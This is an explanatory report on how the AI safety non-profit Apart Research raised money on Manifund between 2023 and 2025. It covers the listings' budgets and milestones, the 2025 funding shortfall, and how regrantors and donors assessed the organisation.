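# Apart Research's fundraising on Manifund

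## What Apart Research does and how a Manifund listing works

Apart Research is a non-profit that recruits and trains people for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs weekend research hackathons and a fellowship in which the more promising hackathon teams write papers. From 2023 to 2025 it sought part of its funding on Manifund, a charitable funding site. Applicants there post their proposals in public and donors can explain in the comments why they gave, which leaves a record that most charity fundraising does not.

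Esben Kran co-founded Apart in 2022, according to a late-2024 listing by Apart Research, and ran it for most of the next three years. The organisation's first Manifund listing, *Six-month support for a Program Manager* (2023), lists Kran as chief executive and Fazl Barez as chief technology officer. By December 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier was Kran's co-director. He also appears in listings as Jason Schreiber. The late-2024 team list gives his name as "Jason Schreiber (Hoelscher-Obermaier)", and the next year's list returns to Hoelscher-Obermaier.

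The 2025 listing named Kran only as co-founder and adviser, and its team list included no chief executive (Apart Research, 2025). In the comments, Apart Research told a supporter that Kran was now chairman of the board and interim chief executive, with the main task of finding a replacement. Jaime Raldúa, listed as the research engineer in 2025, was chief executive by 2026, according to Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*.

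### From a weekend project to a paper

Alex Foote, a data scientist, came to Apart through a weekend research sprint on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Apart originally called these sprints Alignment Jams. In spring 2023, according to Apart Research's *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, people of any skill level formed teams of one to five, worked online or at one of a dozen local sites, and submitted a PDF report. Established researchers such as Neel Nanda, an interpretability specialist, reviewed the reports. Apart supplied every site with questions, speakers and judges, so local organisers did not have to find their own.

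Apart invites teams to join the Apart Lab fellowship based on the judges' assessments, and says it disregards CVs. The fellowship lasted three to six months in 2023 and four to six by late 2024. Fellows work part-time and remotely through four stages. They have a weekly meeting, submit a piece of work for Apart to review at each stage, and are the lead authors of any resulting research.

In Foote's case that was a lead-author publication at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The word "workshop" matters in claims like this one, because workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference. Elsewhere in the same December 2023 listing, Apart Research described its ICLR work that year as being in the workshop track.

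Teams starting today also go through the Studio, a stage Apart added between the sprint and the fellowship in late 2024. About two weeks after the invitation, the team submits a blog post that improves on its weekend report. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* asks for clearer plots, comparison with earlier work and more samples, and advises against new methods because teams will probably take on too much. Those who continue spend about four weeks on a research proposal, which can also be used as part of a grant application. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* says that a reliable person whose proposal fails may still get a place on another team.

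Most participants leave partway through, as Apart intends. In November 2025 Apart Research described a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit, and called the off-boarding of people after a sprint or the Studio "a feature". This is a sensible way to use scarce mentoring time, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Anyone who gets as far as a paper has already passed two or three filters, and some of them would have entered the field without Apart. Funders most want to know the counterfactual effect, which is the part of the results that would not have happened without Apart.

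The programme has since expanded, and in 2026 Apart also offers a full-time, in-person fellowship of six to eight weeks and part-time fellowships with partners. In one of these, described in Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, participants join mentor-led projects.

### The steps of a listing

Manifund, whose legal name is Manifold for Charity, is a US public charity that grew out of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, which compares its open fundraising to Kickstarter. It says it has paid $18 million to 520 projects.

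The applicant begins with a form. Apart's December 2023 listing has the standard questions in full:

- What are the project's goals, and how will you achieve them?
- How will you use the funding?
- Who is on the team, and what is its track record on similar projects?
- What are the most likely causes and outcomes if the project fails?
- What other funding are you getting?

By 2025, the last question was how much had been raised in the past twelve months and from where, which is harder to answer vaguely. In 2023, Apart had listed a range of small sponsorships and some foundations it was applying to. In 2025, it gave a total of about $680,000 and named the funders.

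Applicants can most easily waste space on the question about failure. In its first listing, Apart answered specifically that the programme manager it wanted to hire might prove unable to take over the hackathons, and that the team would then lose its time to managing the new hire. Its planned response included test tasks for the finalists and several full days of handover with Kran. The first risk in the 2025 listing was insufficient funding, which tells a donor little about whether to provide that funding. Further down, Apart conceded that its hackathon model could face diminishing returns on novelty, a real risk that a donor could ask about.

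Next the applicant sets a deadline, a funding goal and a minimum funding amount. The goal is what the applicant hopes to raise. Manifund pays out nothing unless offers reach the minimum by the deadline. Offers are only pledges until Manifund pays out, and donors get their money back if the project misses its minimum or Manifund turns it down.

The choice of minimum shifts risk between a project and its donors. Apart's 2025 listing had a goal of $954,800 and a minimum of $10,000, about one per cent of the goal. The low minimum let Apart keep almost anything it raised, but it protected donors much less. Apart wrote in the proposal that it needed at least $238,700 for three more months of research and events, and that with $120,000 it would have to cut all its programmes. A pledge could therefore go through even if the campaign fell more than $228,000 short of what Apart needed to keep the work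 running. The site enforced only the $10,000 minimum, so donors who wanted to pay only for a surviving programme had to read the milestones in the proposal.

A high minimum also has a drawback, as Manifund found in a small 2023–24 programme where the minimum and the goal were the same. Applicants had to weigh their chance of getting any money against their chance of getting more, and the change confused people. That programme sold shares in projects to investors instead of taking ordinary donations, but the trade-off is the same.

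The listing page sets three conditions: the project must reach the minimum, the applicant must sign a grant agreement, and Manifund must approve the grant. Under the 2026 wording of Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" when the recipient signs, and may still refuse if the project does not fit its mission. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* describes the review as a check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and suits the charity's values. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer often to its regrantors, the people it gives budgets to for making grants. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a project is good, since Manifund leaves that judgement to whoever offered the money.

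Once Manifund approves the funding, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it from there. After that, the recipient needs written consent for any substantive change to the project and must return any unspent money. If Manifund asks, the recipient must also submit a progress report every six months and a final report.

The public part of the follow-up is looser. Donors and bystanders can comment below the proposal, and the applicant can reply and later post updates. On the first listing, Kran answered one regrantor's doubts about research quality by pointing to the projects and published papers. In a later update of two sentences and a thank-you, he wrote that Apart had supported further hackathons with other institutions, and that the Manifund money was covering part of the cost of those its partners had not fully funded. He gave no sums and did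 not mention the programme manager for whom Apart had requested most of the money.

### Regrants, donations and ACX Grants

Apart received money through Manifund in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they all appear on a Manifund page.

One is the regrant, in which a regrantor gives away other people's money at their own discretion and explains each grant in public. Manifund took the model from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund attached to the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022. Manifund launched its version in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and smaller grants from funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to give. Fourteen regrantors received between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Two of the $50,000 budgets went to Manifund staff, who wanted to learn how the site worked for its users.

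A regrantor with a pot of that size could start a fundraiser like Apart's or vouch for it, but could not sustain the organisation alone. Apart's first listing had a budget of $50,000, which would have taken a low-end regrantor's entire pot. Renan Araujo, who had run one of Apart's hackathons for Brazilian students, gave $5,000, explaining that this was a tenth of the pot and that other projects would probably offer more counterfactual impact. Araujo also hoped the grant would encourage others to contribute. By December 2023, Apart estimated that just sustaining its work for six months would cost $164,000, more than three times the size of such a pot.

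Regrantors' budgets have grown since. For 2025, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects. It advised them that an organisation that had already raised a million dollars should be known to larger funders, and that those funders were better placed to cover yearly budgets. Apart was asking for a yearly budget that year, and a regrantor's entire $100,000 would have paid for little more than five weeks of it.

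Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund planned for at least the same amount in 2026 and hoped for $5 million, which would allow budgets of $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 more. It also now accepts regrantors who bring their own money. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* sets a minimum of $50,000 for them, and Manifund offers to handle the agreements and payments.

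That last change blurs the distinction between donors and regrantors, which was fairly clear when Apart began. An ordinary donor on Manifund gives their own money and can direct it only to proposals that applicants have posted. A regrantor can fund those proposals too, but can also write one for someone who has not applied. Formally, both only recommend that the charity make a grant. Donors may also give their money to a regrantor, but they then give up control of it, and Manifund's *Ways to give* rules out a veto over the resulting grants.

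The second route is individual donations, which can be of any size. On the 2025 listing, several former hackathon participants offered between $10 and $60, usually with a comment about how the events had helped them.

The third route is ACX Grants, a programme of the blogger Scott Alexander. In the 2024 round, Alexander and a team of evaluators picked the winners, and Alexander and other donors provided the money. Manifund only hosted the project pages and made the payments. In the call for applications, *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander was reluctant to fund AI safety because of the difficulty of judging such work and possible conflicts of interest. Alexander (2024) still announced $59,000 for Kran on Apart's behalf in *ACX Grants Results 2024*.

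Apart's application for that grant is also on Manifund and looks much like an ordinary listing, but the questions are Alexander's, including one about the applicant's probability of success, which Apart put at 78 per cent. The $59,000 was the sum of two lines, operations and research costs, from the same six-month budget that Apart had posted in its December 2023 listing, so adding the two requests would count that money twice. The award is also not evidence of what Manifund's own regrantors thought of Apart, since none of them had to approve it.

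## What Apart asked for and what it raised

Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, Apart made five public requests for money through Manifund. The first was for $50,000 and the last for almost $1 million. Only the application to ACX Grants definitely raised the full amount.

| Request | Period covered | Asked for | Asked per month | Raised | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 listing | Six months | $50,000 | $8,300 | $10,950 | 22% |
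| December 2023 listing | Six months | $248,000 | $41,300 | $17,732 | 7% |
| ACX Grants, awarded February 2024 | Six months | $59,000 | $9,800 | $59,000 | 100% |
| Late-2024 listing | December 2024 to March 2025 | $452,000 | $113,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| May 2025 listing | Twelve months | $954,800 | $79,600 | $130,926 | 14% |

The figures for the amounts raised by the 2023 and 2025 listings come from a third-party aggregator, not Manifund, and combine regrants with ordinary donations. The ACX grant is separate from both and paid for part of the budget in the December 2023 listing.

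### The 2023 listings

For the first request, Apart Research planned five hackathons in six months, on model evaluations, safety start-ups, safety benchmarks, interpretability and safety standards. Of the $50,000, it set aside $35,000 for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for other expenses, such as marketing and travel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on humanity's long-term survival, already partly supported Apart's general operations.

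The listing raised $10,950, including a $5,000 regrant from Renan Araujo. That would have covered either the prizes, with $950 left over, or less than a third of the manager's pay. Apart had not told donors what it would do with a fraction of the budget, such as how many hackathons $10,000 would fund. This is easy to leave out when most of the budget is one salary, but that is also when donors most need it, because part of a salary isn't enough to hire someone full-time.

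The next listing was better in this respect. In December 2023 Apart Research divided its six-month budget into $164,000 to sustain existing work and $84,000 to grow, and promised to spend on the existing work first. The $164,000 consisted of:

- $105,000 for salaries
- $33,000 for operations and administration
- $26,000 for research costs, including computing and conference travel

The growth money would have paid for two more staff ($44,000), stipends of $1,000 each for 30 fellows, and about 200 hours of outside mentoring at $50 an hour. The listing raised $17,732, which was enough to sustain Apart for less than three weeks and left nothing for growth.

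Apart raised about 60 per cent more money from the second listing than from the first, but it had asked for five times as much, so the share met fell from 22 to 7 per cent. The percentages in the table depend on how much Apart asked for as well as on donors' enthusiasm, so a small share doesn't by itself mean that donors thought poorly of the work.

### The ACX grant

Apart applied to ACX Grants around the same time, before the 29 December deadline. Alexander was then planning to give away about $320,000, including $250,000 of his own money, so Apart was asking for nearly a fifth of the planned total. Other donors later contributed, and the awards came to about $1.3 million.

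Apart Research based its $59,000 request on a worst case in which its other applications failed to cover salaries. In that case, Apart's leaders would apply for grants as individuals, and the ACX money would keep operations and research going. If other funders covered the basic budget, Apart would spend the $59,000 on growth. If they covered growth too, it would hire senior mentors of its own.

This is a sensible way to ask a small funder for part of a large budget, because the funder knows what the money would do in each case. But the funder has to decide before knowing which case will apply, and the counterfactual effect of $59,000 could be much smaller if it adds mentors to a fully funded organisation than if it keeps an organisation from closing.

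Alexander awarded the full sum in February 2024, despite his rule against funding projects in AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He had already made an exception for Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono, whom his evaluators liked and who planned to pass the money on to promising research by participants in an AI safety workshop. He gave no specific reason for funding Apart, describing it only as another group that helps alignment researchers, and joked that he would stick to the rule from then on.

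Several other alignment applicants got nothing because Alexander could not fully evaluate their proposals. The award was therefore a success for Apart, and it brought in more than three times as much as the December listing. But proposal writers can't learn much from it about what persuaded Alexander.

Even with both sums, Apart had less than half of the $164,000 it needed for those six months. Larger funders helped cover the shortfall. According to Esben Kran, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for AI safety and related causes, both supported Apart in 2024.

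### The late-2024 request

By the end of 2024, Apart had a staff of eight FTE and much larger plans. Apart Research sought $452,000 for the four months from December 2024 to March 2025:

- $284,000 for staff, advisers and contractors
- $83,000 for research and administration, including computing and office space
- $46,000 for conference travel and events
- $39,000 as a buffer for unforeseen expenses

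That comes to $113,000 a month, about four times what Apart had needed to sustain itself a year earlier. Apart had raised a little over $500,000 in the previous twelve months, or about $42,000 a month, so the plan required it to raise money roughly two and a half times as fast.

The amount the listing raised is unknown but was probably small. The proposal drew one comment, from a user who asked why AI safety mattered when dangerous machines did not yet exist. The following May, Apart listed three institutional funders as sources of its income and no Manifund donors. That list is only indirect evidence, since Apart may have left out smaller sums.

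### The emergency campaign of 2025

Apart opened its last and largest listing in May 2025, a month before its funding was due to run out. It budgeted $691,200 for eight full-time-equivalent staff ($86,400 each), $156,000 for programme costs (including $102,000 for travel) and $107,600 for overheads. Nearly half of the overheads would go to Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that handled Apart's accounts and legal support and gave it non-profit status.

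The $954,800 total was the most Apart had sought on Manifund, but it covered a whole year. Per month, it was about 30 per cent less than the late-2024 request. Apart had already reduced its funding goals before the emergency became public.

The proposal had four funding milestones:

- **$120,000:** Apart would keep a presence in AI safety and continue to develop its automated tools, but would cut staff and all its programmes.
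- **$238,700:** Research and events would continue for three months.
- **$477,400:** The work would continue until the end of 2025.
- **$954,800:** The work would continue into 2026.

The upper three milestones are exactly a quarter, a half and the whole of the annual budget, so a donor could easily see how long a gift would fund Apart. The $120,000 milestone is harder to interpret because Apart did not say how many people would stay on or what they would produce without any programmes.

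Apart also told donors what its results would cost, and the figures were much higher than those it had given six months earlier. In late 2024, it put the direct cost of a published paper at $7,266, including some staff support. In 2025, it said $100,000 would pay for four papers, or $25,000 each. The stated cost of a hackathon rose from between $2,000 and $12,000 to about $16,700, and the cost per participant rose from as little as $30 to about $67.

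The later prices probably include a share of salaries and overheads that the earlier ones left out. If so, they are a more accurate guide for someone who is paying for the whole organisation. The earlier prices cover only what one more paper or event costs once the staff are in place. Apart didn't explain the change, and a donor who compared the two listings could easily have concluded that it had become three times less efficient.

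Apart Research's campaign drew ten offers totaling $346 in its early days, and the total was still $346 with three weeks left. A past donor then posted *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. The donor had once taken part in a hackathon and had given Apart about $300 the previous December. The donor wondered whether Apart had abruptly lost a major grant, why it seemed to have no cash reserve, and whether it had hired too fast. The donor also asked why Apart had to raise as much as $10,000 before Manifund would pay out anything. That amount was less than four days of Apart's planned spending.

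The listing eventually raised $130,926. The first ten offers averaged about $35. At that average, reaching the total would have taken almost 3,800 donors, so most of the money must have come from much larger gifts.

The $130,926 Apart raised on Manifund was a poor result by its own milestones. It was just above the level at which Apart expected to cut all its programmes, and a little over half of what it needed for three more months. Yet in November 2025 Apart described its hackathons, Studio and fellowship as running at full capacity. The most likely explanation is that it had money from other sources, though the milestones may also have been too pessimistic. Apart was also taking donations outside Manifund during the campaign, and directed readers to its own website for a total that included them, so the $130,926 was only part of what it raised.

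### Apart's other income

Manifund was never Apart's main source of money. In the year to late 2024, Apart raised over $500,000 from funders including LTFF, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants. The ACX award was less than 12 per cent of that, and the $17,732 from the December 2023 listing would have been less than 4 per cent.

In the year to May 2025, Apart raised about $680,000. The sources it named were SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

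In December 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Apart totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, which was within $1,000 of what Apart's 2025 Manifund listing raised. A further grant, of $161,280 for monthly hackathons, followed in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. The three Manifund listings with known totals raised $159,608 in regrants and donations, slightly less than that one grant.

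Kran wrote in the forum thread that Apart had enough restricted funding, which can be spent only on the research project it was given for, but lacked general support for its staff and its work with new researchers. Apart did not say how much of the $680,000 was restricted, so a donor reading the proposal could not tell how much of it Apart could spend on its core team.

### Why the money ran short

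Kran explained that LTFF had rejected Apart's application. Apart had been highly confident when it applied because it believed it had done better than promised with its previous grant. According to Kran, the application was the second-highest rated of those handled by Apart's contact at LTFF, but the fund was short of money and could not afford a grant of that size.

Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. Another forum user suspected that it had withdrawn its support and that other funders had followed. Kran replied that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn nothing and that its smaller grants had been pivotal. But he said they were a minority of Apart's income, and he found it hard to understand why the foundation had not supported Apart's growth. The January 2025 grant would also be a minority share, a little under a quarter of the $680,000 if Apart counted all of it.

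Kran said the campaign was late mostly because funders were slow to reply, which he called normal in the field. He added that US government cuts to science had left more researchers competing for the same private money. Neither LTFF nor Open Philanthropy gave its own account in the thread, and a fund that rejects an applicant politely may well emphasize its budget more than its doubts about the applicant.

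Kran then listed what Apart could have done differently, and much of the list concerns forecasting. Apart should have tracked shortfalls at the foundations it relied on, and been less sure that its past results would win the next grant. It had expected funding for AI safety to grow as AI became more capable. It had also planned its growth by extending its 2022 to 2024 income trend, which did not continue in 2025. Kran thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer, though he noted that its budget had grown by no more than half in a year.

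The rest of Kran's list is about contact with funders. He said Apart's leaders should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where they could have answered funders' doubts before a decision. In his experience, Apart tended to hear those doubts only after a rejection, when it was too late to answer them. He also said Apart should have told the effective altruism and AI safety communities more about its work, and sought donors outside AI safety. Elsewhere in his reply, Kran regretted giving too little space in applications to participants' personal stories, which had mattered more than Apart expected.

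He also believed people had an outdated view of Apart as a hackathon organiser for undergraduates. He estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the participants were mid-career technical professionals and that most staff time went into the research programme.

The late-2024 budget supports Kran's point about growth. Apart was then planning to spend far more than its income, with no large new grant to justify it. Apart made all four forecasting mistakes because it treated money it expected as money it could build a team on.

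Kran was less critical of Apart's timing, calling the late launch a minor point and saying he thought the team had acted as well as it could. This seems too generous. By his own estimates, better communication takes about six months to bring in money, and donors from outside the field usually take two years. A campaign that opened a month before the money ran out could reach few people who did not already know Apart.

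Kran's reply also left the question about a cash reserve largely unanswered. The 2025 budget had no buffer, though the late-2024 budget had included one equal to about ten days of spending. Apart planned to spend the full $954,800 within the year, so even raising all of it would have left the organization just as exposed to the next rejection. Donors may dislike paying for reserves, but an applicant has a strong case for including one when its main risk is a late or negative reply from one of three funders.

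Kran's view that the AI safety field gave too much weight to funders' lack of enthusiasm is more debatable. He pointed to the many investors who had turned down Amazon and Airbnb, and to the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to win grants for her work on mRNA. These cases show that funders can be badly wrong, but they are famous because they succeeded, so they can't be used to judge how many rejected projects deserved rejection. Kran argued more convincingly that when only three funders pay for this kind of work, one fund's budget problem can close a programme regardless of its quality.

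Apart made its next public request in November 2025, inviting gifts of $1,000 to $12,500 for its programmes and $80,000 to $100,000 for key hires. The range for hires includes the $86,400 per person in the May budget, so a single donor could now pay for one post without worrying about whether the other seven would be funded.

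## How regrantors and donors judged the proposals

Richard Ngo, a regrantor and AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave Apart $100,000 in June 2025, about three-quarters of what it raised on Manifund that year. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists a total of about $135,000 for the campaign, slightly more than the aggregator's figure. Ngo explained his grant in one sentence, saying that hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart seemed to have done it very well.

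The grant was twice the maximum Manifund suggested for a single project and five-sixths of the total Ngo regranted in that year's programme. Without it, Apart would have raised about $35,000, far below its lowest milestone. Donors of much smaller amounts often wrote much more, so most of the reasoning useful to proposal writers comes from people who gave $5,000 or less.

### Does the model find talent cheaply?

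Renan Araujo had used Apart's service before funding it. Araujo worked on Condor Camp, which looks for future AI safety researchers among Brazilian university students, and was trying out formats that might cost less than a camp. A hackathon was one option, but it would have been too much work to prepare alone. With Apart's support, Araujo ran an event on AI governance in April 2023 with about 30 participants.

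Commenting on Apart Research's *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Araujo described a former camper who was not working on AI governance. The camper led a team at an event, won an honorary prize and used the project to get into a fellowship at CHERI, a Swiss organisation concerned with existential risk. The event also kept some other former campers engaged.

This is good evidence that Apart saves organisers work, since Araujo knew what the alternative would have involved. It is weaker evidence that hackathons find talent, because Condor Camp had already found this person. Araujo also gave no figures for comparing the hackathon with the camp.

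According to the listing, Apart wanted $50,000 for five hackathons, and its first 13 had averaged about 70 participants. At that rate, 30 participants would cost roughly $4,300. If the hackathons bring one in every 30 participants back to the field, that is a low price for a research career that would not otherwise have happened. But the estimate relies on a single event and leaves out the staff costs that other funders were paying.

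Araujo expected the model to become more useful as it grew, because mentors and judges could focus on the best projects worldwide and local organisers would not each have to repeat the same preparation.

Araujo was less sure about the quality of the research, and wondered whether Apart was putting too much effort into publishing work that might not be very good. But conference reviewers gave the teams outside feedback, and the prospect of a paper was a strong incentive. Araujo asked to hear from someone with more technical expertise.

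Kran replied that the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how short the events were. That praise allowed for the short format, so the work could still have been weak as research. He also called the publication process an underrated way to train researchers, since its deadlines produce code, talks and posters as well as a paper. Nobody in the thread offered the technical assessment Araujo had asked for.

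Araujo kept the gift to a tenth of the pot but hoped it would encourage other donors, and at least one followed. Yashvardhan Sharma, who also did community building, wrote that the decision to support Apart was based mostly on deference to Araujo, plus a brief look at Apart's work. Sharma liked hackathons as a way for people to test whether AI safety suited them, and recommended that Apart mentor teams afterward, introduce participants to employers, publish success stories and track participants' careers.

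Kran answered that the fellowship already provided the mentoring, and that past participants in Apart's programmes had found jobs at Apart, Oxford and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He conceded that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone's career.

Anton Makiievskyi, who wrote a shorter endorsement, had heard great things about Kran, believed the previous hackathon had gone well, and thought further rounds were relatively cheap.

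The three judgements were not independent. Sharma relied on Araujo, and Makiievskyi relied on Kran's reputation. In its newsletter, Manifund described Araujo's regrant as matching a $5,000 donation from Makiievskyi, who was then volunteering for the site and gave the money personally. Araujo and Makiievskyi together gave $10,000 of the $10,950 that the listing raised. Only Araujo described working with Apart, and that was at a governance event, which gave little insight into the technical research that made up most of the proposal.

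When Manifund introduced Araujo as a regrantor, it hoped Araujo's network across South America, India and Southeast Asia would turn up opportunities that other grantmakers might miss. The Apart grant is an example of this working. Regrantors chosen for their contacts will often already know the applicant, so a second opinion from someone without that connection is particularly useful.

Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a research training programme that some of Apart's participants later join, and so could have compared those participants with other MATS applicants. Kidd gave $5,000 to the December 2023 listing and another $10,000, in two gifts, to the 2025 campaign, according to Manifund.

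Kidd often explains such grants in detail, and for a weekend course in Australia gave the cost per participant ($459 to $596), listed reservations and declared possible conflicts of interest. Kidd gave no comparable explanation for the 2023 gift to Apart, and Manifund's list of regrants shows no reason for the 2025 gifts. Apart may have raised less from other funders as a result. Manifund believes that early public comments by Kidd and another regrantor, Evan Hubinger, probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from SFF, which was also one of Apart's main funders.

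Soroush Pour, an ordinary donor, also gave $10,000 to the 2025 campaign and praised Apart for drawing on some of the world's most untapped pools of talent. Neither Pour nor Ngo discussed how much Apart spent finding that talent.

### Would the results have happened anyway?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with a regranting budget of about $50,000, asked the hardest questions about the December 2023 listing. Sempere was considering a small grant and told Apart Research that the project looked "shiny", with a thoughtful write-up and good indirect signs of success. But Sempere had four doubts, starting with why others had not already funded Apart.

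Apart Research replied that for much of 2023 it had only two full-time-equivalent staff, who were fully occupied with improving its programmes, and that with four it could now take fundraising seriously. This explains only part of the lack of other funders, since Apart had asked for $50,000 on the same site a few months earlier and raised about a fifth of it. Sempere would have learned more from a list of the funders Apart had approached and their answers. Still, the lack of other funders turned out to be a poor guide to Apart's prospects, because SFF and LTFF both supported it the following year.

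Sempere also wondered whether the application was exaggerated. Apart said it had been careful not to overstate its case and that all the numbers were correct, and it offered more evidence.

The event figures in the two 2023 listings are consistent, with 13 hackathons and over 900 participants by the middle of the year, and 19 hackathons and 1,248 participants by December. The wording is less careful. Apart Research wrote that it had "secured impactful research roles" for its fellows, then added in brackets that two of them were "on track to secure" positions at Oxford. The proposal mentions those two fellows three times. The exaggeration is small, but it justified the question, and Apart could have corrected the line in its reply.

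Another doubt was whether donors should fund individual researchers directly rather than through Apart. Apart argued that aspiring researchers almost need a peer-reviewed publication, preferably as first author, and are much less likely to get one quickly without structure and guidance. It also said that its sprints found talented people whom other funders would overlook.

The argument about overlooked people is more convincing, because donors cannot fund researchers they have never heard of. But it only justifies paying for the sprints, since once Apart has found someone, a donor could give that person a grant directly. Only about 12 per cent of the budget was for fellows' stipends, and the rest would have gone to the organisation and its running costs.

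Sempere thought the biggest problem might be working out Apart's counterfactual effect. If someone attends a hackathon and later gets a research position at Oxford, a donor can't easily know whether they would have got something similar without Apart.

Apart answered that a paper is often critical to a fellow's career. Fellows had reported that their job interviews were mostly about their Apart project, and one interviewer had called the programme a strong part of a fellow's résumé. Apart also claimed that fellows were less likely to turn a weekend project into a good paper without its help. It admitted that evidence for this was "harder to come by", and offered only the fellows' own belief that they could not have achieved as much alone.

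Even if both claims are true, they don't fully answer Sempere. A fellow without an Apart paper might have joined another programme and talked about a different project in the interview. The proposal included one counterfactual measure, a survey in which 80 per cent of sprint participants rated the event as at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But participants could rate the weekend that highly even if it didn't change their careers.

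Apart could have run a better test by comparing the later careers of people who just got into the fellowship with those of people who just missed out. The two groups would probably have been similar in ability. With only 24 fellows by then, the result would have been rough, but more informative than testimonials. The comparison would have required the career tracking that Sharma had suggested and Apart had lacked the capacity to do.

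Sempere concluded that someone ought to evaluate Apart in depth because so much money was at stake, but later expected not to have time to do it and set aside some money in case. Sempere gave $50 to the 2025 campaign.

Nobody else did a proper evaluation either, probably because it might take several days, which is hard to justify for a $5,000 donation. Donors also couldn't rely on Manifund to do it for them. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that names Apart among the groups then raising money, concluded that Manifund lacked the resources to evaluate every organisation.

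### Is the organisation sound?

In 2025, regrantor Gavin Leech, co-founder of the consultancy Arb, compared Apart with BlueDot, Nontrivial, AISC and aisafety.info, four other programmes that bring newcomers into AI safety. Three of the four also struggled to get money from institutions. This is a better answer to Sempere's question about missing funders than Apart's own, because it suggests that funders were wary of this kind of work in general.

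Leech then went through a checklist, and Apart passed on its leaders' technical knowledge, friendliness, honesty and clear thinking, practical work with outside feedback, and the number of people it reached. Leech was less sure that Apart had support from established people in fields such as machine learning, safety and governance, and marked that criterion "mixed?". It is the criterion most relevant to research quality, on which Araujo had wanted an expert opinion two years before.

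Leech pledged $4,500, about a twentieth of the money in the account. The checklist mostly covered whether Apart was competent and pleasant to deal with, and had no entry for counterfactual effect or cost. Two weeks earlier, Leech had reviewed a philosopher's proposal under both headings and given it $10,000. Leech considered that project very cost-effective at $40,000 per FTE. Apart budgeted more than twice that per FTE for pay alone, though its staff also supported dozens of fellows. A donor comparing the two reviews would have wanted to know how Leech weighed that.

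Leech also worried that a target of almost $1 million might put people off by making their own gift seem small, but added that showing the full figure was honest. It is impossible to tell from the campaign whether the target put anyone off, because every donor saw the same one. Apart could have been just as honest by making the cost of the next three months its goal and keeping the annual budget in the text. A $5,000 gift would then have covered about 2 per cent of the goal instead of 0.5 per cent.

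A later version of the listing partly addressed the problem by telling donors what gifts of different sizes would pay for. Apart Research said $5,000 would support one fellow, including conference attendance, so Leech's pledge would have covered most of the cost of one fellow. An applicant with a large budget would do well to include such a list from the first day, when there are few donations on the page to encourage others.

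Apart Research mentioned Kran's change of role in its reply to Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, and thanked him for supporting the campaign. Manifund lists no grant to Apart from Chen's regranting budget in 2025, so any money he gave would have been personal.

Apart said that Kran, its interim chief executive, was also building Seldon, a for-profit start-up that it described as a sister organisation. Seldon would help companies working on security for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) grow quickly, while Apart would continue with public-interest research and mid-career training. Apart expected the two organisations to help each other. It also said it was reorganising its staff and changing its priorities after recent strategy retreats.

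Donors needed this information in the proposal. Apart was asking them to fund a full year in which its founder would be working on another organisation and someone else would take over. Apart discussed six kinds of risk in the listing, including public scepticism about AI safety, but not the loss of its chief executive. The reply to Chen gave no date for the appointment and no details of how Kran would divide his time or whether Apart would own any part of Seldon. A founder's new company can easily compete with the old organisation for staff and ideas, even when their missions are similar.

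Apart at least had a potential successor in Raldúa, whom it named in its reply as one of the leaders looking for a new chief executive.

### What participants and event hosts could judge

Past participants wrote most of the early comments on the 2025 listing. When Apart Research had raised its first $346, the page had 13 comments, all favourable, and eight of the commenters had also pledged money.

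The most useful comments described how the events had helped. Eitan Sprejer wrote that a weekend project gives people early in their careers something to show when they apply for research internships. Lucie Philippon described the hackathon reports as first publications. Jeremias Ferrao, who gave $60, had taken part in the hackathons and the fellowship and published a first paper at a conference workshop. These accounts fit Araujo's story of the former camper who used a hackathon project to get a fellowship. Participants know whether they used their reports in applications, so their comments are good evidence of that.

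The testimonials are much weaker evidence of Apart's average effect. People who lost interest after a weekend, or whom Apart did not invite back, had little reason to visit a fundraising page two years later. Apart claimed more than 3,500 participants, and either a very good programme or a mediocre one could produce 13 happy ones. Apart also deliberately included personal stories in the campaign, as Kran explained in the replies to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*.

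Event hosts were better placed to judge Apart's value to organisers. Erin Robertson, who had hosted three hackathons in London, wrote on the first listing that they made it possible to run technical events without spending much effort on mentoring. Robertson and Araujo hosted in different places, and both found that Apart saved them a lot of work. Hosts with bad experiences may have kept quiet, but the claim is specific, and a donor could check it by asking a few more hosts.

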